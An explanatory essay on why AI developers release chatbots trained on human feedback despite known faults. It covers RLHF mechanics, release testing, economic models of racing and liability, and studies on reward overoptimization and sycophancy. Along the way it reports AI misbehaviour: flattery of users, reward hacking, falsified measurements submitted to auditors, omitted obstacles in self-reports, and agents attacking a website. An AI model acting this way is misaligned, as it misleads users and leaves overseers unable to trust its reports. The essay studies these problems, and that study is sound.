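# Why AI developers release language models trained on human feedback with known problems

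## How human feedback shapes a chatbot, and what counts as a known problem

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how such a model from Meta continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then runs on through governors, senators and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call all of this further training post-training. Its best-known part is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a measure learned from people's judgements.

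RLHF did much to turn language models into products the public wanted to use. It also trains models to give answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that are false or bad for them. Developers have more than once released a chatbot, or kept one running, after their own tests or staff had pointed to a fault in it. Understanding why requires knowing how the training works, what developers check before a release, and what counts as knowing about a fault.

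### From example answers to a trained model

The standard procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the older GPT-3. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to write example answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts.

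Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts a contractor saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the team trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the numbers to people's choices:

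P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The probability that a person prefers A to B is a logistic (S-shaped) function of r_A − r_B. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the contractors made.

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, and Lambert points out that adding a hundred points to every score changes nothing. The reward model therefore contains information about which answer people preferred, but not about whether either was good enough. That information is also noisy. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in their training data with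 about 70% accuracy.

The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model receives a prompt, from a set of about 31,000, and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads these answers. Because the reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, a model that chases its score too hard ends up exploiting its errors. The training objective therefore carries a penalty:

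maximise the average of: r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, as it stood before this step, gave it. Training aims for the highest score after subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the model has become ten times as likely to give some answer, the penalty on that answer is about 2.3 times β. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its starting point to raise its score. InstructGPT's training also included a term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well, because training on ratings alone had made it worse at several standard language tests.

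The penalty limits how much training changes the model but doesn't determine the direction of the change. If the contractors slightly prefer flattering answers, those answers earn higher scores, and β only affects how much the finished model flatters.

Developers took up the method because it worked. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should have rested on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often (21% against 41%). But the contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model, "since this is what we really care about". The team acknowledged this mismatch in the paper and left the "difficult design decisions" for later.

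### What a product in use adds

A company with a chatbot on the market can learn from far more than 40 contractors. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT uses many reward signals, which are scores that make some answers more likely in training and others less likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, some whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and some whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the resulting model.

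Users contribute most visibly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI added a reward signal based on them in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and later judged that it had probably made the model more sycophantic, that is, readier to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Users also choose between two answers side by side. In May 2025 OpenAI mentioned such choices as a way of comparing versions of a model, and by August they had a part in training too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a component called the router decides which of several models will handle a question, and it learns continuously from users' preferences between responses, from the moments when they switch models, and from measured correctness. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model on its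 tests, risks and limitations.)

Language models can also do the rating. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a model receives instructions and two answers, and its stated preference replaces a person's at about a tenth of the cost. Anthropic's version asked the rating model to choose the less harmful of two responses, and the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say. The critics object that the less harmful answer may still do harm. Comparing answers in pairs has this weakness whether the rater is a person or a model.

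Training on mathematics and code depends less on people's opinions because a program can check the result. Training on these checks has grown quickly. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that Lambert worked on, used about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Reasoning models since then have relied far more on checkable tasks, and some 2026 recipes train specialist models separately, then merge their skills into one model.

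RLHF is thus one of several sources of faults in a released chatbot. GPT-3 invented facts more often before human feedback than after. Deception can come from the text used in the first training pass, or from reinforcement learning in which a fallible grader fails to catch a bluff, as OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 card. GPT-5.1 often used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classed this as reward hacking, which has little to do with flattery and means scoring well on the reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure. OpenAI attributed even the flattery in the GPT-4o update to a combination of changes, including some to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. An outsider who can only talk to the finished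 model has little chance of tracing a fault to one signal.

### The checks before a release, and which of them counted

In the same May 2025 post, OpenAI described how it reviewed a candidate model. It first ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff then talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks", to catch what automatic tests miss.

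Safety evaluations checked whether the model met a set standard, mostly for harm that a malicious user might try to do with it, and also covered its answers to people asking about suicide or health. If a model might be among the most capable yet, OpenAI tested whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack it to find weak points, which is called red teaming. In the final check, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with those for the existing version.

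Only some evaluations are launch-blocking, meaning that failing them stops a release. Developers just track the results of the others. In May 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking evaluations were safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious use. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. It had no release test for sycophancy. So the faults to be expected from training on approval, which affect ordinary users with no bad intent, were mostly either tracked without blocking a release or left out of release testing. Other developers may have chosen different launch-blocking tests.

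One weakness of the A/B test is that developers use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train an update and to help evaluate it. An update that has learned to please people will therefore tend to do well on the test.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even where the only evidence was a rough proxy or testers' impressions, and to add tests for sycophancy. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 includes such tests. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so a good result on this offline test was roughly to be expected. The early A/B figures are stronger evidence because they come from real conversations. The fast version gave sycophantic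 answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. The card gives no pass mark, so it is unclear what score would have stopped the release.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. By June 2026 it was also testing candidate models on recent conversations. It removes the old model's last answer, has the candidate write a new one, and counts the bad results. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate later seen in use, though the worst errors were nearer tenfold. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. Unlike fixed tests, it doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand which prompts will bring out a fault. OpenAI conceded in December 2026 that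 fixed tests cover only risks it already knows about, as the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026).

The largest change followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. It has introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards. Because the attack prompted these changes, the new rules rely heavily on sandboxes, network isolation and monitoring. Those measures don't stop a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear, so OpenAI should still be held to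 its May 2025 promise on that problem.

### Four ways for a developer to know

A problem counts as known if the developer released the model, or kept it in service, after observing the harmful behaviour or after its own staff or testers had warned of it. Such cases differ considerably in how much anyone knew.

The plainest kind of known problem is a fault that the developer measured before release. The fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and for sexually exploitative content, but OpenAI released it and promised improvements. Evidently, a decline on a test that can block a launch does not always block it. OpenAI explained that an earlier model, o4-mini, did about as badly on the first test, and that staff who read the failures on the second judged them to be of low severity. Between the versions of 15 August and 3 October 2025, according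 to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers rose from 0.785 to 0.910 on sexual exploitation, but only from 0.780 to 0.791 on threatening hate.

Outside testers also supply measurements. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found before GPT-5's release that the model would sometimes submit falsified measurements to auditors, though it deceived less often than its predecessor o3. The pattern has continued since GPT-5. OpenAI's card for the GPT-6.2 models, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that they are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work.

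Developers sometimes only suspect a problem when they release a model. Before the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because test scores and user data were good. The testers had not named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Such a vague warning is easier to overrule than a measured result, though it is also easier to blame the company in hindsight for overruling it.

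Researchers predict some faults that nobody tests for before release. OpenAI had people studying emotional reliance by May 2025, and the GPT-5 card described such problems as important but apparently rare. Yet OpenAI had no release test for them when the August 15 version went out. When it ran one afterwards, that version gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the cases on emotional reliance and 27.3% of those on delusions, psychosis and mania. OpenAI had built the cases around known failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. This is a borderline case of a known problem, because the company's own researchers had raised the risk in general but nobody had measured it in this model. If only academics outside the company had warned of it, it would not count. The definition is lenient toward developers that never test for a fault, because they can't have observed it.

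Finally, a developer may find a fault after release and leave the model in service while it works on a repair. Unlike a release, this doesn't require a decision, because the model stays in service until someone decides to withdraw it. In August 2025, when GPT-5 was already the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI published a list of ways its systems could fall short in sensitive situations. It was still working to strengthen the safeguards in long conversations, among other things, while people continued to have such conversations with ChatGPT.

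## Economic models of the decision to release

A developer that knows of a fault can hold the model back for repairs, or release it and repair it later. The simplest economic model of this choice compares two costs. Let C be what a delay would cost the developer in lost revenue, extra work and customers who go to a rival. Let H be the expected harm from releasing the model as it is, counted in money over everyone it affects. The developer bears only a share of that harm, λ, through lost customers, damages, fines and bad publicity. If a delay would remove all the harm, a developer that cares only about profit releases the flawed model when

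C > λH

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying release costs the developer C = 40 and prevents harm worth H = 150. Delay is then better for people as a whole. If the developer's share of the harm is λ = 0.2, it expects to bear 30, which is less than the cost of delay, so it releases. At λ = 0.3 it expects to bear 45, so it waits. The threshold for λ is C/H, here about 0.27. If delay would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to about 0.53. C includes anything that makes an early release more valuable, such as what the developer learns from use, and a successful lawsuit raises λ.

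H, the expected harm, depends on what the developer believes. Suppose its testers give only a vague warning, as some of OpenAI's did before the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and the developer estimates a 10% chance of a harm of 150 and a 90% chance of no harm. H is then 15, and the developer releases the model even if it would bear all of the harm itself.

A test could show whether a model is harmful, but a developer with a low λ has little reason to pay for one. At λ = 0.2, the test is worthless to the developer because it would release the model even if it knew the model was harmful. At λ = 0.3, a perfect test would save the developer 5 in one case out of ten, so it would pay at most 0.5. The same test is worth 11 to society as a whole, since in one case out of ten it prevents harm of 150 at a cost of 40. A low λ can therefore lead developers to skip tests as well as overrule their results,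 though this arithmetic is not evidence that cost explains why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025.

### Races between developers

C also depends on what rivals do. If a competitor's upcoming launch raises the cost of waiting from 40 to 70, the threshold in the example rises from 0.27 to 0.47.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, differences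 in capability affect who finishes first more than differences in safety do.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s·e to it, so it gains εse/μ. Against this stands the added risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting where gain and loss are equal:

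s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is more than 1

When μ (the importance of capability relative to safety) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level, s, of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and enmity halved to 0.5, both teams take full precautions.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% if each team knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to move faster, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. Chatbot developers publish test scores when they launch a model, which puts them closer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities.

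In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner loses its whole prize if there is a disaster, so no team can leave all the harm to others. Teams still cut precautions because losing the race also leaves them worse off. The remedies the paper discusses therefore aim to change the race itself, through more trust, joint projects, mergers, agreements to be more careful, and research directions in which cutting corners gains little. Liability and reputation play no part in the analysis. The model fits chatbot releases only loosely, because no single launch has ended the competition and a flawed chatbot usually causes harm short of a disaster.

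Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all three then at OpenAI, allowed for a race with no finishing line, in which companies compete to stay ahead. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety, and defects if it doesn't. Let a be its payoff when both companies are careful, b when it alone is careful, c when it alone is careless, and d when both are careless. If it expects its rival to be careful with probability p, being careful pays when

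p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

In an invented example, a careful company earns 10 if its rival is also careful (a) and 2 if its rival is careless (b), while a careless company earns 12 (c) and 4 (d) in the same two cases. Carelessness pays 2 more whatever the rival does, so both companies end up with 4 when they could have had 10. If customers turn away from a company caught being less careful than its rival, and this lowers c from 12 to 9, being careful pays more when a company puts the probability that its rival will be careful (p) above two-thirds. Reputation then makes a safe outcome possible, but the companies still have to trust each other. An executive's public call for a slower pace can raise p if rivals believe it.

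Liability and regulation also change the payoffs by lowering c and d. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Law and the market have made them bear more of the cost of their failures, so their λ is higher.

How far this argument applies to AI depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be very valuable, because late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for clearer rules. They add that modeling the game as a single round is too pessimistic, since companies that meet repeatedly can build trust or retaliate. A company may also fall short on safety without deciding to.

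### Providers and the firms that use their models

Many companies offer the public chatbots that run on another company's model. A travel agency, for example, may pay a developer for the model behind its customer-service bot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much each side would spend on safety when one developer supplies several competing firms. The model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes does harm, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The firm may then be fined or lose reputation, while the developer has no direct losses and gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

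The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. Everyone maximises profit and foresees the later steps. A firm's cost per unit sold, before the provider's fee, is

c₀ + h / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here c₀ is the cost with a perfectly trained model and h is the size of the avoidable safety cost. The provider's safety data is n and the firm's own is k. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general data is less useful for a firm's particular tasks, and β sets how fast accidents fall as data grows. A firm adds data until the last example costs as much as it saves. That gives it a target T for k + n^ρ:

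T = (βhS / f)^(1/(1+β)), and k = T − n^ρ (or 0 if the provider has already reached T)

S is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its unit cost, and f is the cost of one more training example. If T is 100 and the provider contributes 60, each firm adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, each firm adds only 20, so the travel agency's bot is exactly as safe as before. Until the provider's contribution passes T, raising it only saves the firms money.

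Competition between the firms pushes investment above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals, so part of what it gains by preventing accidents comes from them. In Tsoy's formulas, five firms with β = 1 and products halfway to being interchangeable aim for about 1.5 times the level that maximises industry profit. This is slightly below the best level when consumers' gains are also counted, although fiercer competition can push firms above it. With more competitors, each firm also sells less and so has less profit to protect through safety spending. Going from two firms to five in this example lowers T by about 17%.

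The provider may do too little for a different reason. Its work benefits every firm it supplies, so its return grows with the number of customers, but it earns that return only through fees it negotiates after doing the work. With a subscription fee, it captures a share φ of what the work is worth to each firm, where φ is its bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, provided the firms would still add data of their own at either level. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each one negotiates alone. When the fee depends on the amount of text processed, the provider captures and invests even less. With enough customers, however, the provider may do all the safety training itself, and possibly more than would be best for the industry.

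Tsoy then worked out what regulation would do, assuming perfect enforcement. A minimum safety level for the firms' products has no effect if it is below T. If it is above T, the products become safer and the provider does at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's own model has a weaker effect. While the provider's contribution remains below T, the firms cut their own training to match, so the industry saves money but the products are no safer. Fines for accidents raise h, which raises T. Subsidies make safety data cheaper. They raise safety if they go to the firms when the firms still add data, and to the provider when the firms don't.

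Fines and minimum standards reduce profits, and a strict enough standard drives the provider out of the market or makes the firms go back to working without the model. Subsidies avoid that but need public money. Tsoy found no case in which a weak rule makes products less safe. Such cases do occur in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which has a single firm and does not treat competition directly.

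Making the provider liable does not always increase investment in safety. If a law moves part of the existing cost of accidents from the firms to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and safety stays the same. Investment changes only if the law adds costs that neither of them paid before. Even then, investment may rise or fall, because new liability makes accidents more expensive but also shrinks the business that safety spending protects. The relevant λ in this market is therefore the share of the harm that the provider and firms bear together.

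Tsoy's model leaves out time, so no company gains by launching a month earlier. When Tsoy adds rival providers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same, whereas in the race models more rivals usually mean less safety. The results differ because companies racing for speed gain by skipping precautions, while companies competing on cost gain by having fewer accidents, provided that they pay for those accidents.

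The model also assumes that more safety data always reduces accidents, and it includes RLHF as one way to use that data. This assumption is reasonable for insults or bad legal advice, but it doesn't hold for flattery, because more ratings with the same bias would only strengthen the flattery. Flattered customers also usually don't complain, so the firm may see little cost to avoid.

### Harm that the developer does not pay for

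Economists speak of a market failure when a product harms society in ways that its production cost doesn't reflect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) applies this idea to AI. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace. Much of the harm falls on third parties, such as people depicted in sexual images made without their consent. Extra testing may immediately reduce a company's market share. Legal liability may not solve this problem, because responsibility is divided among model developers, application builders, the companies that deploy the product and its users. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

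Sycophancy is hard to fit into this account because the person harmed is often the customer. In the standard theory of product safety, as Askell and colleagues summarise it, customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, so the company bears the cost. This only works if customers can judge the danger. Someone who loses money on a bad business plan may never connect the loss to the chatbot's praise of the plan. The developer's λ can then be low even though no third party is involved.

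Very large harms lower λ in another way, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Askell and colleagues note that it may therefore give too little weight to a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes mandatory insurance against catastrophic risks, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions. It also argues that managers probably put short-term revenue ahead of long-term safety, and that AI start-ups are under pressure to survive as well as to win. A founder who fears running out of money will see delay as worse than the lost sales alone.

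Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had 272 respondents, disagreed about how incentives affect release decisions. One expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harm was probable. Another said developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because they fear the backlash. Neither opinion is based on an observed release decision.

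### Customers, reputation and investors

Developers have several reasons to delay a release. One is that business customers can lose money when a model fails. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, found that large US banking groups that invest more in AI have higher operational losses per dollar of assets, largely from external fraud, problems with clients and system failures. Banks with such losses have a reason to pay for reliability. However, the study measured investment in AI in general, based on the banks' AI-skilled staff, so it doesn't show how much faulty chatbots cost.

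Reliability also attracts ordinary users when they can see it. People preferred InstructGPT, which invented fewer facts, to GPT-3. Fixing faults that users can see therefore serves both profit and safety. Reputation strengthens this incentive, because one failure reduces a company's future sales of all its products. Many people in these companies also care what their products do. Askell and colleagues assumed that companies seek only profit in order to study a bad case, but said that they didn't find this assumption plausible.

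Investors' reactions are easier to measure than moral motives, at least in principle. An event study compares a company's share return after some news with the return expected from the market's movement. Researchers add up the difference, called the abnormal return, over a few days. If AI incidents regularly produced large negative abnormal returns, managers would have a strong reason to prevent them.

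The evidence that AI incidents cause market losses for companies is thin. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at US companies, and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. But it covers only five companies, so one company's bad week can skew the average. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), finance researchers at VU Amsterdam, write that much less is known about how markets price the downside risks of AI than about its benefits.

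Research on cyberattacks gives a reason for caution about estimating losses from share prices. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) found share-price losses after attacks that looked highly significant at first, but the significance disappeared once the researchers corrected their standard errors, with exceptions including data breaches and attacks on health companies. AI news can also move the index that serves as the benchmark, as the consultancy Brattle describes in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). If a chatbot failure lowers the developer's shares by 5% and an index of AI companies by 2%, a study that uses this index will report a loss of about 3%.

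Even a clearly measured fall in the share price would not determine λ. The fall reflects investors' estimate of what the incident will cost the company, which is λH. A loss of 30 could mean harm of 150 with λ at 0.2, or harm of 60 with λ at 0.5. The method also requires a share price, which OpenAI did not have when it released the GPT-4o update in 2025. At a large listed company, a chatbot's problems may affect too little of the business to change the share price measurably. A known fault that never reaches the news does not affect the share price.

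### What nobody has measured

All these models treat a company as a single decision-maker that weighs known odds. A real release involves testers, managers and researchers who may disagree about H, and some may never hear of the fault. The race models also assume that finishing first is valuable, and Tsoy assumes similar firms, no catastrophes and a technology that doesn't let one firm drive out the others.

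None of the economic models uses data from actual releases. Estimating C requires a developer's own figures for the users and revenue it lost through a delay, and no developer appears to have published them. H is hard to estimate for flattery or false reassurance because the harm happens in private conversations and may take months to appear. No one seems to have measured λ for any chatbot. Enmity between developers and p, their trust in one another, are useful in an argument, but nobody has a scale for them. Tsoy's formula for accidents borrows its shape from studies of how AI models improve with more data and has not been fitted to a fault such as sycophancy. The value of φ depends on private contracts.

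The simple inequality is therefore easy to fit to any case after the fact. If a developer releases a model with a known fault, λ may have been low, C may have been high, or the developer may have underestimated H. If it underestimated H, making it pay for more of the harm would have changed little unless this also led it to test more carefully.

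## Experiments on what training for approval does to a model

A chatbot can turn from candid to flattering simply because its training gives more weight to approval. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. A candid answer has quality 0.8 and approval 0.5, and a flattering one has quality 0.6 and approval 0.9. Training scores each answer by

reward = quality + w × approval

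where w is the weight on approval. At w = 0.3 the candid answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. At w = 0.6 the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. The switch comes at w = 0.5, and nobody on the team needs to want flattery for it to happen.

A third answer, equally candid but kinder, might have quality 0.8 and approval 0.8, and would beat the other two at either weight. Training for approval does harm when the model can't produce such an answer, or when training doesn't find it. Experiments are needed to determine how often that happens.

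### Pushing a reward model too far

In the oldest of these experiments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised for too long against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

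They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas to the true score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the model's drift from its starting point. The drift is the average of the log term in the training penalty described earlier. The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its peak true score of 1 at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers the true score to about 0.66, even though the imitation scores the chosen answers higher than those chosen from 150.

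Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the theoretical point that how much drift a developer can allow must depend on how many comparisons it has collected.

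A developer can catch this kind of failure by showing the finished model's answers to new raters, who will dislike them. Sycophancy is harder to catch because the new raters may like the answers too.

### What raters reward

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in 2022 using tests written by language models, and found that larger models tended to be more sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reported sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

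Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, then looked for the cause in the company's own training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices about 71% of the time on pairs it had not seen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

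When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. This is roughly the result to expect if both truth and agreement raise an answer's reward.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so counting all agreement overstates the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used a language model to judge the user's claim as well as the answers in three datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable answer in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The gap was a little smaller in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, which collected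 choices from people in five countries.

Much of this preference for agreement concerned claims on which the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have no general taste for flattery, and that who the raters are and what instructions they get matter a good deal. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because the largest gap came from people judging answers to their own prompts on an open website, which resembles feedback from a chatbot's users more closely than the other two collections do.

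### How training magnifies a small preference

In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why even a preference this weak can do a lot of damage.

They start from the training objective described earlier, the average score minus β times the drift from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution:

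π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z

The trained model's probability of giving answer y is its probability before training multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β makes the factor grow faster with the score.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

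p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

The share of agreeing answers goes up exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If a model almost never agreed before training, the share changes little unless the difference between m₁ and m₀ is very large, because there are few agreeing answers to multiply.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one with probability P, the difference between the two scores is

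r₁ − r₀ = log(P / (1 − P))

Suppose P is 60% for every such pair, so that agreeing answers score 0.41 higher, and suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. With the same rater preferences, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 39% when β = 1, 76% when β = 0.2, and 96% when β = 0.1. If the raters had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 0.2 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. Training can amplify a preference in either direction, so a fairly small change in the raters' preferences can produce a very different chatbot.

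Training can make agreeing answers more common even when they score lower on average than correcting ones. Suppose all correcting answers score 0.5, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, and gentle training with β = 10 makes them slightly rarer. With stronger training at β = 1, however, the few high-scoring agreeing answers outweigh the rest, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 43%. A team that finds no sycophancy in an early version could therefore still produce some by training further in the same way.

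To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they then applied best-of-n, sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

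The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. In the experiment, the reward models also favoured correction on most prompts, so RLHF reduces sycophancy in many conversations while increasing it in others. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the increase is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who share a misconception will prefer answers that repeat it. If they are right, a thumbs-up signal like the one in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o is riskier than ratings from hired contractors.

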